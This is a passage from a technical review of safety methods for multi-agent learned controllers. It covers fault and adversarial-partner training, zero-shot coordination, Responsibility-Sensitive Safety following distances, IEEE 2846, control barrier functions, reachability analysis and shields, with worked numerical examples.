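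The two objectives can select very different policies. In the invented payoffs below, a car in the narrow street meets an oncoming driver who yields 99 percent of the time. If the driver keeps coming, a car that drove on crashes, while a car that edged forward can still stop and reverse.

| Policy | Driver yields | Driver keeps coming | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | −100 | 8.90 | −100 |
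| Edge forward | 8 | −5 | 7.87 | −5 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Driving on gives the best average, even though the car then crashes once in 100 meetings. Edging forward would have a better average only if more than about 2.1 percent of drivers kept coming. Staying parked gives the best worst case however rare such drivers are, because $p$ does not appear in the worst-case formula. Trained agents show a milder form of the same problem. Mguni and colleagues note that an adversary directly opposed to the agent often makes it so cautious that it performs worse.

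A compromise is to give the worst case a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_\pi \; \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim p}\,J(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\pi,\sigma)\Big]$$

Any $\lambda$ between about 0.01 and 0.61 selects edging forward. Minimising the maximum regret, the measure from the previous section, selects it too. Edging forward never scores more than 5 below the best policy for a given partner, while staying parked can score 10 below it and driving on can score 100 below it.

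The worst case also depends on which partners are in $\Sigma$. If the set included a driver who rams parked cars, every policy would have a worst case of −100, and the formula would give no reason to prefer one over another. Staying parked is also an option only for machines that can stop safely, and an aircraft in flight cannot.

### Faults that cost something

Mguni and colleagues seek a compromise of this kind with MARTA, a method for training teams that share a reward. It adds two players to the team's $N$ agents. At each step, a *switcher* decides whether an agent should fail and which one, and an *adversary* controls the faulty agent. The adversary either acts at random, like a broken actuator, or picks the most harmful actions. The healthy agents follow their own policies and learn to cope with the faulty agent's behaviour.

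Each fault has a cost $c$, and the switcher tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + c\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{fault at } t\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the team's reward, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when there is a fault and 0 otherwise. The switcher therefore benefits from causing a fault only where doing so lowers the team's expected reward by more than $c$. Training approaches the pure worst case as $c$ nears zero, because faults can then happen everywhere, and becomes ordinary training when $c is so large that there are no faults. Engineers who have no good basis for choosing $c$ can instead give the switcher a fixed number of faults. The number left becomes part of the state, so the switcher can learn to save them for when they do the most harm. In Traffic Junction, a game in which agents cross intersections on a grid, the switcher concentrated its faults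 at the intersections and at the entries and exits.

The mathematical result concerns the value $v(s)$ of this game in each state $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the team's immediate reward for joint action $a$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows. One update of the values is then

$$(Tv)(s) = \min\Big\{\; c + \min_{i,\,a^i}\,\max_{a^{-i}} Q(s,a^i,a^{-i}), \;\; \max_{a} Q(s,a) \Big\}$$

The first option is the value if the switcher makes agent $i$ fail, and the second is the value if everyone works. The researchers prove that $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses $v$ and $v'$ closer together:

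$$\lVert Tv - Tv' \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert v - v' \rVert$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a thousand updates shrink the gap between two guesses to at most 0.004 percent of its original size. The game therefore has exactly one value, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. The researchers also prove that a version of Q-learning, which estimates these values from experience, converges.

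The proof covers only values stored in a table or computed by a linear formula, and the researchers state that it does not extend directly to the deep neural networks used in their experiments. It also does not show that the value is good, since a game in which the team always crashes has a unique value too. In the formula for $T$, the healthy agents choose their actions after the faulty action is fixed, as though they could see it immediately. A real car detects another car's failure only after a delay, which can determine whether it stops in time.

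The researchers added MARTA to two standard algorithms, QMIX and the similar VDN. In Traffic Junction, where scores are negative and higher is better, the average score with faults rose from −54.2 to −48.2 with QMIX and from −40.1 to −24.9 with VDN. In a game where pursuers have to catch an evader, it rose by about 21 percent with both algorithms. In this game MARTA also did better than M3DDPG, an established minimax method, when added to the algorithm on which M3DDPG builds. Training with randomly timed faults gave much worse results than training with faults at chosen moments.

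The largest gain, 116.7 percent, came from a StarCraft battle with three units on each side, where the average score rose from 2.57 to 5.57. The size of that gain is very uncertain because each average covers only three training runs, and the standard deviation for the 2.57 average was 3.14, larger than the average itself. The Traffic Junction results are more relevant to safety because the researchers also counted the share of games with at least one collision, which MARTA clearly reduced. But the faults in these tests could end at the next step, unlike most breakdowns.

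### Broken links and lost teammates

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack the links between agents instead of the agents' performance. At the start of each training game, their method splits the team at random into a smaller group $G_1$ and a larger group $G_2$. It measures the connection between them as mutual information, written $\mathcal{I}$, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

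$$\mathcal{I}\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\big) = \mathcal{I}\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t\big) + \mathcal{I}\big(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\big)$$

Here $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $\tau_t$ for the history. The first term on the right measures how much the smaller group's next observations depend on the larger group's actions. The method reduces this by blanking out the parts of each observation that reveal most about the other group. The second term measures how closely the two groups' actions are related. The method reduces this by sometimes replacing the smaller group's actions with those least related to the larger group's, which in a battle often means retreating. It does this more often once the team wins at least 80 percent of its games.

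The researchers then disabled one randomly chosen unit, which had never happened in training. The table gives the percentage of StarCraft battles won, averaged over five training runs. The middle column shows the best of seven other methods meant to make teams robust.

| Team | Ordinary QMIX | Best other robust method | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 0 | 3.1 | 25.0 |
| Three stalkers | 5.2 | 55.4 | 93.5 |
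| Five mixed units | 0 | 8.3 | 81.7 |
| Eight marines | 13.3 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| Nine mixed units | 80.8 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Ten mixed units | 51.0 | 81.2 | 92.7 |

The gains are large, and the method did not lower the win rate in normal play. The teams also learned useful new behaviour. For example, when the attack drove away the healing unit, wounded units walked to it, got treatment and returned to the fight. However, some of the tests used to choose the method's settings also included a disabled unit, so the gains may be somewhat smaller for a fault that those tests did not include.

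Under the interaction-breaking attack, policies hardened in other ways won between 0 and 39 percent of battles, while policies trained against it won 78 to 92 percent. Under another attack, Wolfpack, which disrupts one agent and then those that react to it, policies trained for Wolfpack did better than those trained against the interaction-breaking attack in four of the six battles. These results agree with the earlier finding that robustness to one disturbance does not reliably carry over to another.

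*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, de Souza and Endler, November 2026) suggests that some teams need no fault training. The researchers simulated drones that fly over ground sensors and collect their data, with one to eight drones in each training mission. A team of eight produces eight times as much experience per step as a single drone, so they chose each team size $N$ with a probability proportional to $1/N$ to keep small teams from being underrepresented.

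They then tested the policy with drones that failed permanently during a mission. A policy trained without failures completed 99.6 to 99.7 percent of missions, whatever the failure rate. Policies trained with failures did no better, completing 98.9 to 99.6 percent. This is because a team of five that loses a drone becomes a team of four, and the policy had already been trained in teams of four.

A comparison with a fixed team size supports this. The researchers trained another policy only with teams of five, then raised the failure rate until every drone but one failed at the first step. The fixed-size policy's success rate fell sharply, while the varied-size policy's stayed high. This difference was large, but each condition had only one training run, so small differences between the policies are weak evidence.

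The result depends on how the drones failed. A lost drone disappeared from the other drones' observations at once, and any drone could do any other's work, so the remaining drones could detect the loss and take over. In the button game described earlier, the healthy agent received no such signal. A drone that kept reporting its position but stopped collecting data would pose a similar problem. The team would still appear to have five members, so training with teams of four might not help.

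### Partners with different habits

Training with faults does little to prepare a controller for a partner that works well but behaves in unfamiliar ways. Engineers need a varied set of competent training partners for that, and collecting enough human data to build the set is expensive.

One common method, fictitious co-play, starts with several separate self-play runs, which tend to settle on different conventions. Engineers save copies of each policy at different stages of training, so that the copies range from clumsy to skilled. They then freeze the copies and train the controller to work with them. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built a set of 45 such partners for comparison by saving 15 training runs at three levels of skill. Another method, maximum entropy population-based training,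 rewards the partners for acting differently from one another. According to Anwar and colleagues, the controller then gets extra practice with the partners that are hardest for it to work with.

Other-play relies on the symmetries of the task instead of a set of partners, but both sides have to train on the same task. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic when the developers do not know each other. For example, rescue robots from different manufacturers may have different sensors and somewhat different models of the disaster area, so they may clash even if both developers use other-play.

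State blocking, published in May 2026, creates variety by making parts of the task unattractive. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick one or more states $\tilde s$ that came up in earlier play, such as a cook standing at a certain spot in the kitchen, and lower the partner's reward near them:

$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}$$

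The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The partner still has to finish the task, so it finds another way, such as walking around the other side of the counter. Blocking a different state produces a different habit. Blocking an essential state, such as the place where a cook picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the method learns to select such states less often. The controller does half its training with these partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the ordinary reward and no information about which states are blocked.

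In one test, four agents on a small grid had to divide four goals among themselves, which they could do in 24 ways. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious co-play raised the score with these unfamiliar partners to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. The gains were smaller in the cooking game Overcooked. In one of the harder kitchens, state blocking scored 168 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 107 for the best alternative, but this was about a third lower than its 246 with copies of itself. The unfamiliar partners were trained by the same method with different random numbers, so they differed less from the agents being tested than another company's software would.

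The researchers also had 40 people play 60-second rounds of Overcooked with agents trained by each method, without telling them which was which. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and players rated them the smoothest to work with. These results are better evidence than scores from agents playing each other, because the agents had trained without human data. Still, scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents, people have little time to learn an agent's weaknesses in a 60-second round, and a collision in this game causes only a brief delay.

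Simmons and colleagues instead give simulated partners some human limitations. These partners act on delayed information, need time to recover after each new input, and do not notice small changes in speed or angle. They were tested in a moon-landing game in which the partner controls the side thrusters and the learned agent controls the main engine. In preliminary results, these partners played more like people than unrestricted agents did. Agents trained with them matched the best alternatives when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners. The researchers have designed a study with human players to check whether an agent's performance with unfamiliar simulated partners predicts how well it works with people. Most research on unfamiliar partners relies on simulated pairings, so many published results would be weakened if they predict this poorly.

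### Inferring what kind of partner it is

A controller that treats every partner alike has to compromise between them. It can do better if it works out what kind of partner it has met. Du and colleagues describe the standard approach, in which engineers prepare a policy for each of several known types, and the controller classifies a new partner from its actions and picks the matching policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of type $k$ after the partner has taken actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ is

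$$P(k \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \;\propto\; P(k) \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(a_j \mid o_j, k)$$

where $o_j$ is what the partner could observe at step $j$.

The payoffs from the start of this section show both the benefit and the danger. Suppose now that 5 percent of drivers keep coming. A car that cannot tell drivers apart should always edge forward, for an average of 7.35. Now suppose the car watches whether the other driver slows down first. Drivers who will yield do so 90 percent of the time, and drivers who will keep coming do so 30 percent of the time, perhaps because of a pothole. After seeing a driver slow down, the car puts the chance that the driver will keep coming at

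$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.017$$

This is below the break-even point of 2.1 percent, so the car drives on. If the driver does not slow down, the car edges forward. Its average reward rises to about 7.64, but it now crashes in 1.5 percent of all meetings, while the car that always edged forward never crashed. Acting on this inference made the car more dangerous, even though the inference was correct given the evidence.

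The car in this example has a complete list of driver types and how often each occurs, but in practice a partner may belong to no known type. The probabilities assigned to the known types still add up to 1, so the controller can assign almost all of the probability to a wrong type. For instance, a stalled car looks like one that is yielding. If the controller's only types are "yields" and "keeps coming", the probability it assigns to "yields" rises the longer the car stands still. This error does no harm until the driver restarts the engine. A malicious partner can exploit the same weakness by yielding until the controller relies on it to do so.

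Inference is harder still when the partner is out of sight, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train a controller to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it tends to do. They tested it on four layouts with 12 partners it had not trained with. In an open layout it scored 249, against 165.5 for the best alternative. In the layout with the smallest gain it scored 25.4 against 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

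The training targets for the partner's location limit the controller's overconfidence. They mix the partner's true position, which is available only during training, with all the places the partner could have reached since the controller last saw it. After a long absence, those places cover the whole map. The location estimate therefore widens with time, and it depends mainly on how fast the partner can move. The estimate of the partner's habits is more likely to be wrong with a new partner, because it is learned from the training partners, whose habits may be different.

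### Whether this makes deployment safe

These methods make controllers less dependent on their training partners. They can also help with partner behaviour and failures that were absent from training, such as a disabled unit for the StarCraft teams, a lost teammate for the drones and a human partner for the cooking agents. But the results do not show that a controller trained this way is safe to deploy.

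The first reason is the level of failure. Researchers mostly report average rewards or win rates, and almost every result comes from a game or a simulator. A team that wins 87 percent of battles after losing a unit still loses 13 percent. The drones failed about one mission in 250, although a failure meant only that some data went uncollected. By the rule from the previous section, even a perfect record over the 2,000 missions in each test would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 1.5 in a thousand. That limit is 750 times the break-even rate of two in a million in the earlier driving example. The collision counts from Traffic Junction and Overcooked are closer to what an engineer needs, but they compare training methods and do not estimate the risk of any real machine.

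Fault training also makes faults far more common than they are in use. In MARTA's main tests, the chance of a fault at each step was between 10 and 60 percent. In the payoff table, when the share of drivers who keep coming rises from 1 to 10 percent, the best policy changes from driving on to edging forward. This is probably an improvement for a car, but the fault rate, or the cost $c$, then determines how much delay the car accepts to avoid a crash. Engineers who choose these numbers to get the highest score may not realise that they are making a decision about safety.

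The most basic limit is that training with a set of partners still assumes that future partners will resemble that set. A developer who trains with 45 partners can claim good results with those 45 and with others that are similar enough, but nobody has a reliable way to measure "similar enough". The hardened StarCraft policies had trained against other kinds of disruption, yet in the worst case they won none of their battles under a new attack. Adding that attack to the training set fixes the known weakness but not those still undiscovered. Holding back whole kinds of partner for testing, instead of a few individuals of each kind, would at least give a more accurate estimate of how a controller copes with unfamiliar kinds of partner.

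Mguni and colleagues count it as an advantage that MARTA needs no separate safety check while the controller is running, since such checks take computing time and become harder with more agents. But without a check, the network's action goes straight to the steering and the brakes, even when a partner does something that training did not prepare the network for.

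## Distance rules, shields and barrier functions that override unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the machine it steers. At each step the controller proposes an action, and the filter checks whether that action could lead to an unsafe state. Safe actions pass through unchanged, and the filter replaces unsafe ones, usually with the closest action that passes the check or with firm braking. The filter is simple enough for engineers to read, test and sometimes prove correct, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

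With a filter in place, engineers have to show that it stops every dangerous action the network proposes, rather than know how the network will react to every partner. But whether an action is dangerous depends on what the partner does next, so the filter needs its own assumption about the partner's behaviour. This assumption is a number or formula that somebody chose, so engineers can find and change it, as they did with the faulty condition in TCAS after the Überlingen collision.

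The filter also needs correct information about the scene. The Cruise car that hit a bus in San Francisco braked late because its software predicted the bus's movement from the front half instead of the rear. A filter that measured the gap to the rear half independently would probably have braked earlier, but one that took its input from the same software would have had the same error.

### A safe following distance

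The best-known rules of this kind for driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases them on the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

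Like Kalra and Paddock, the researchers doubted that test driving could prove a car safe. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate their target of one death per billion hours of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

The rule against hitting a car from behind can be written as a formula. The rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case the rule allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car may accelerate at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$.

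During the response time, the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops within $v^2/2b$. The initial gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

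The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The rule allows for the front car braking at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car could stop in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is $10.4 + 57.8 - 25$, or about 43 metres.

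When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Each safe moment leads either to another safe moment or to a braking manoeuvre that ends in one, so the filter does not have to predict far ahead. It can also calculate a limit for each neighbouring car separately and apply the strictest, which keeps it fast in dense traffic.

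Now let the front car brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops within 20 metres, which leaves the rear car 5 metres short. When the rear car reaches the stopped car, its speed is

$$\sqrt{21.5^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 52.8} \approx 6.3 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 23 km/h. The rear car kept its distance, responded in time and braked as hard as the distance rule required. The researchers acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

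The rear car may still be able to avoid the crash. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would have been enough, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. The duty to avoid accidents would require the rear car to brake harder or steer away if it could. The crash therefore happens only if a wet road, worn tyres or a heavy load prevents harder braking and there is no room to steer away.

Engineers could instead assume harder braking from the start. The table shows the downside of this in the example, with 5-metre cars in a single lane.

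| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| Instant stop | 68 m | 980 |

No value in between is certain to be high enough. Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), part of a project with Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but owners can fit better brakes and tyres. The rear car's braking is also uncertain, because brakes can overheat or get wet. A single worst-case value covering both icy hills and flat, dry roads would produce gaps too long for most customers to accept. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow classes and proving safety for each. The remaining risk is that the car misjudges which class it is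 in.

Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula itself and supplied a correction. The formula's proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Suppose that in the example the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8. The formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop behind the front car's stopping point. But the front car starts to slow first, and the rear car closes in by about 2.4 metres before its stronger braking takes effect. If the initial gap is smaller than that, the cars collide while both are still moving.

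For cars that meet head-on, the rule requires both to brake. On the narrow street, with each car at 30 km/h, a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², each needs about 10 metres to stop, so a gap of 20 metres is enough if neither speeds up before braking. The rule permits this gap only because it assumes the other driver will brake; if the oncoming car does not, a car needs a gap of 26 metres to stop before the other reaches it, as calculated earlier.

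### What other road users can be expected to do

The values in these formulas determine which partners a car must be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them. The 2020 paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* makes the same case by comparison with human drivers, who do not expect the car ahead to brake like a race car. It notes that an automated car that did expect this would leave enormous gaps and annoy the drivers behind it.

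IEEE, an international engineering association, turned this idea into a standard, IEEE 2846. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and having a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of a set of common situations, the standard lists the aspects of other road users' movement for which a developer has to assume limits. For example, the developer has to assume a limit on how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, and limits on the sideways speed, sideways acceleration and driver response time of a vehicle alongside.

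The standard does not specify how large these limits should be. In early 2022, IEEE found only two relevant regulatory precedents. German rules allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would have covered the hard-braking car in the example. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

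The maximum speed a car assumes for pedestrians greatly affects how cautiously it must drive. A literature review for the standard lists maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running, the last of which is about the top speed of the best sprinters. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the walking speed, but in about a quarter of a second at the running speed. A car that assumed anyone on the pavement might sprint into its path would have to drive very slowly through town.

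The definition also sets no threshold for how rare a behaviour must be before developers may ignore it. A small test fleet would probably never encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles, but the same event would occur about 27 times in Waymo's 270 million miles. As a fleet drives more miles, its developer can measure rarer behaviours and may have to widen an assumption that was reasonable at launch.

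IEEE's working group published the standard in April 2022 and later added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose and validate the values. The group lists an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, as completed and awaiting publication. The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, so it would not have addressed the mistake about the bus. It also does not guarantee that a car that follows it is safe overall.

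### Blame and prevention

Soon after Mobileye published its rules, critics asked whether they prevented crashes or mainly settled who was to blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the rules' guarantee as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident. The theorem follows immediately from the paper's definition of responsibility, under which only a car that broke the policy can be responsible. The paper leaves as an open problem whether every accident has at least one responsible party.

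Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the rules' inventors, wanted them to settle blame. He argued in 2018 that manufacturers and suppliers would be liable for accidents, so the industry needed "a model that clarifies the notion of blame" (quoted in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*, 2018).

But Shashua (2017) rejected the charge that the rules were only about liability. In his reply to critics, *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, he pointed out that the rules forbid a car with a green light from hitting a vehicle that has run a red one. They also allow a car to cross a solid line to avoid a collision if it does not cause another. He added that the rules gave sensible results in all 37 types of crash in a US government study, which together covered 99.4 percent of six million crashes.

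The duty to evade is a good answer to the claim that a car may follow the rules and still let a crash happen. But it also relies on an assumption about the other driver, because the car plans its escape by predicting that they will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate. A driver who swerves back at the last moment can make that plan fail. The review of crash types is weaker evidence, because it compares verdicts reached under the rules with human judgement and does not measure how many of the crashes the rules would have prevented.

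The braking example also shows how the rules can assign blame wrongly. They require the front car to brake no harder than the assumed maximum, so a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child has broken them. Under the rules, the car that hits this driver from behind may be blameless, though most people would disagree. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² would correct this verdict but require the longer gap. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the related objection that the rules can assign responsibility to a car that helped other road users by breaking them.

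*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated collision between a car and a pedestrian in which one party's behaviour was proper under the rules at every step. The study used only some of the rules, so the full set might have prevented the collision. Still, the objection is right about what the proof guarantees, which is that a car following the rules will not hit anyone from behind while the vehicle in front stays within its limits. Preventing all collisions requires everyone to comply, and *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on the same model, accepts that hardware failures, sensing errors and software bugs will sometimes prevent compliance.

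### Control barrier functions

Distance rules need a separate formula for each kind of encounter. A control barrier function gives engineers a more general method. They choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only actions $u$ that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the inequality holds at every moment, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative.

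If the controller proposes the action $\pi(o)$, the filter applies the closest action that passes:

$$\min_u \lVert u - \pi(o)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The learned policy thus keeps as much freedom as safety allows, and corrections begin gently instead of with an emergency stop.

With several agents, $\dot h$ depends on what all of them do, so somebody has to divide up the duty to keep it high enough. Suppose two robots drive towards each other. The gap between them is $d$, it closes at speed $w$, and each robot can brake at up to $b = 1$ m/s². If both brake fully, the gap shrinks by $w^2/4b$ before they stop, which suggests the barrier function

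$$h = d - \frac{w^2}{4b}, \qquad \dot h = -w + \frac{w}{2b}\,(u_1 + u_2)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two robots' braking rates. Let each robot drive at 2 m/s, so that $w = 4$, and set $\alpha = 1$. At a distance of 6 metres, $h$ is 2 and the inequality requires $u_1 + u_2 \ge 1$. An equal split has each robot brake at 0.5 m/s².

If the robots are only 4 metres apart, $h$ is zero and the requirement becomes $u_1 + u_2 \ge 2$. Each robot has to brake as hard as it can. Both travel 2 metres in 2 seconds and stop just in time. If one of them does not brake, the other would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what it can manage. The collision comes when

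$$2t + \left(2t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\right) = 4$$

which gives $t = 4 - \sqrt{8}$, or about 1.2 seconds. The robots meet at a combined speed of 2.8 m/s, although one of them did exactly what its filter required.

The split need not be equal. A loaded lorry, for example, might take a smaller share of the braking than a small car. Some researchers train *responsibility-aware* barrier functions, which divide the duty according to how responsible each agent is. The 2025 paper on feasible actions suggests training them with its own measure, based on how much one agent's movement reduces another's options. Whatever the split, each filter is safe only if the other agent takes the remaining share.

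### Planning for the worst partner

An engineer who does not want to rely on the partner can compute which states are safe whatever it does. This is *reachability analysis*. It treats the encounter as a game in which the controller tries to keep the smallest safety margin as large as possible and the partner tries to make it as small as possible:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controller}}\; \min_{\text{partner}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x_t)$$

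Here $\ell$ is the safety margin, such as the distance between two robots, and $x$ is the state from which the game starts. The controller can stay safe when it starts from any state where $V(x)$ is at least zero. The filter leaves the learned policy's actions unchanged while the state is well inside this region and takes over at the edge.

The robots need a larger gap if the partner may keep coming at 2 m/s, because a robot that merely stops will still be hit. It has to brake and then reverse until it is moving backwards at 2 m/s. This takes 4 seconds, in which the partner travels 8 metres, so the robot needs a gap of 8 metres instead of 4, as well as free space behind it. The barrier function above also starts to brake the robot when the gap falls below 8 metres, but so gently at first that the robot can no longer escape a partner that never brakes.

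If the partner can also accelerate at 1 m/s² with no limit on its speed, no gap is enough, because its acceleration cancels whatever the robot gains by braking and reversing. Reachability analysis therefore still needs an assumption about the partner, but the assumption is about what the partner can physically do rather than what it will choose to do, which is usually easier to defend.

On a road, a controller has very few safe options if it must allow for everything other cars can physically do. Any oncoming car can cross the centre line within a second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, where no action it takes can protect it. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". In practice, engineers here too consider only foreseeable behaviour by the partner, so the result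 depends on the same choices as a distance rule.

Calculating $V$ also requires a lot of computing power. A common method divides each variable into steps and calculates $V$ for every combination of steps. With 100 steps per variable, four variables require 100 million values and six require a trillion. Each additional partner adds several variables.

### Barrier functions learned from data

An engineer can write down $h$ by hand for two robots in a line, but this is much harder for a hundred drones among obstacles, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained such a network together with the policy. Each agent considered only its neighbours, so the number of agents could change, and the researchers used a policy trained with 8 agents on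 up to 1,024. At run time, a further step corrected actions that violated the learned condition.

Scaling up in this way shows that the method does not need retraining for every team size, but the inequality may still fail in some states because training only penalises violations where they occur. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such a penalty merely encourages safety. A guarantee would require a proof that the network satisfies the inequality in every state.

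Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, use a barrier condition only during training. Their function $B$ counts the agents lost in a state and adds a discounted estimate of losses still to come. High values are bad here, so the condition requires $B$ to shrink at each step:

$$B(s') \le (1-\lambda_B)\,B(s)$$

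Suppose $\lambda_B$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 2. The next value of $B$ should then be at most 1.8. If it is 2.3, the policy incurs a penalty of 0.5. The method averages these penalties over all the states the team visits, so one such violation in 100 steps adds only 0.005 to the loss.

Hazra and colleagues report that the penalty made teams learn faster and lose fewer agents in StarCraft II, and they also tested it in a driving simulator. They penalised the whole team because the loss of one agent is seldom the fault of that agent's policy alone. The penalty improves the policy during training but doesn't prevent unsafe actions after deployment, so it could reduce how often a filter has to intervene but cannot replace the filter.

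### Shields computed from a model

A *shield* is a filter that software computes in advance from a formal model. The model lists the possible states and actions and every state that each action might lead to. Starting with $W_0$, the set of states that are not themselves accidents, the computation repeatedly removes states from which an accident has become unavoidable:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

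If a car is one metre from a wall at 20 m/s, every action leads to a crash, so an early round of the shield's computation removes that state. Later rounds remove the states that inevitably lead to it. When no more states can be removed, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the remaining states.

A shield lets the agent explore during training without causing accidents, as long as the model is correct. But the agent gains no experience of the states the shield keeps it away from, so engineers cannot safely remove the shield afterwards.

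A *central shield* computes which joint actions are safe for the whole team. It restricts the agents as little as possible, since one agent can take a risk that another agent's action offsets. But the agents must communicate constantly, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If every speed and distance has 100 possible values, three cars in a line have five variables and 10 billion states, while ten cars have 19 variables and $10^{38}$ states.

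Researchers have tried to reduce this by giving each region of the environment its own shield, which covers the agents currently there. Brorholt and colleagues note that these *factored* shields help only if few agents interact at once. *Dynamic* shields cover groups of nearby agents and merge when groups meet. They check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

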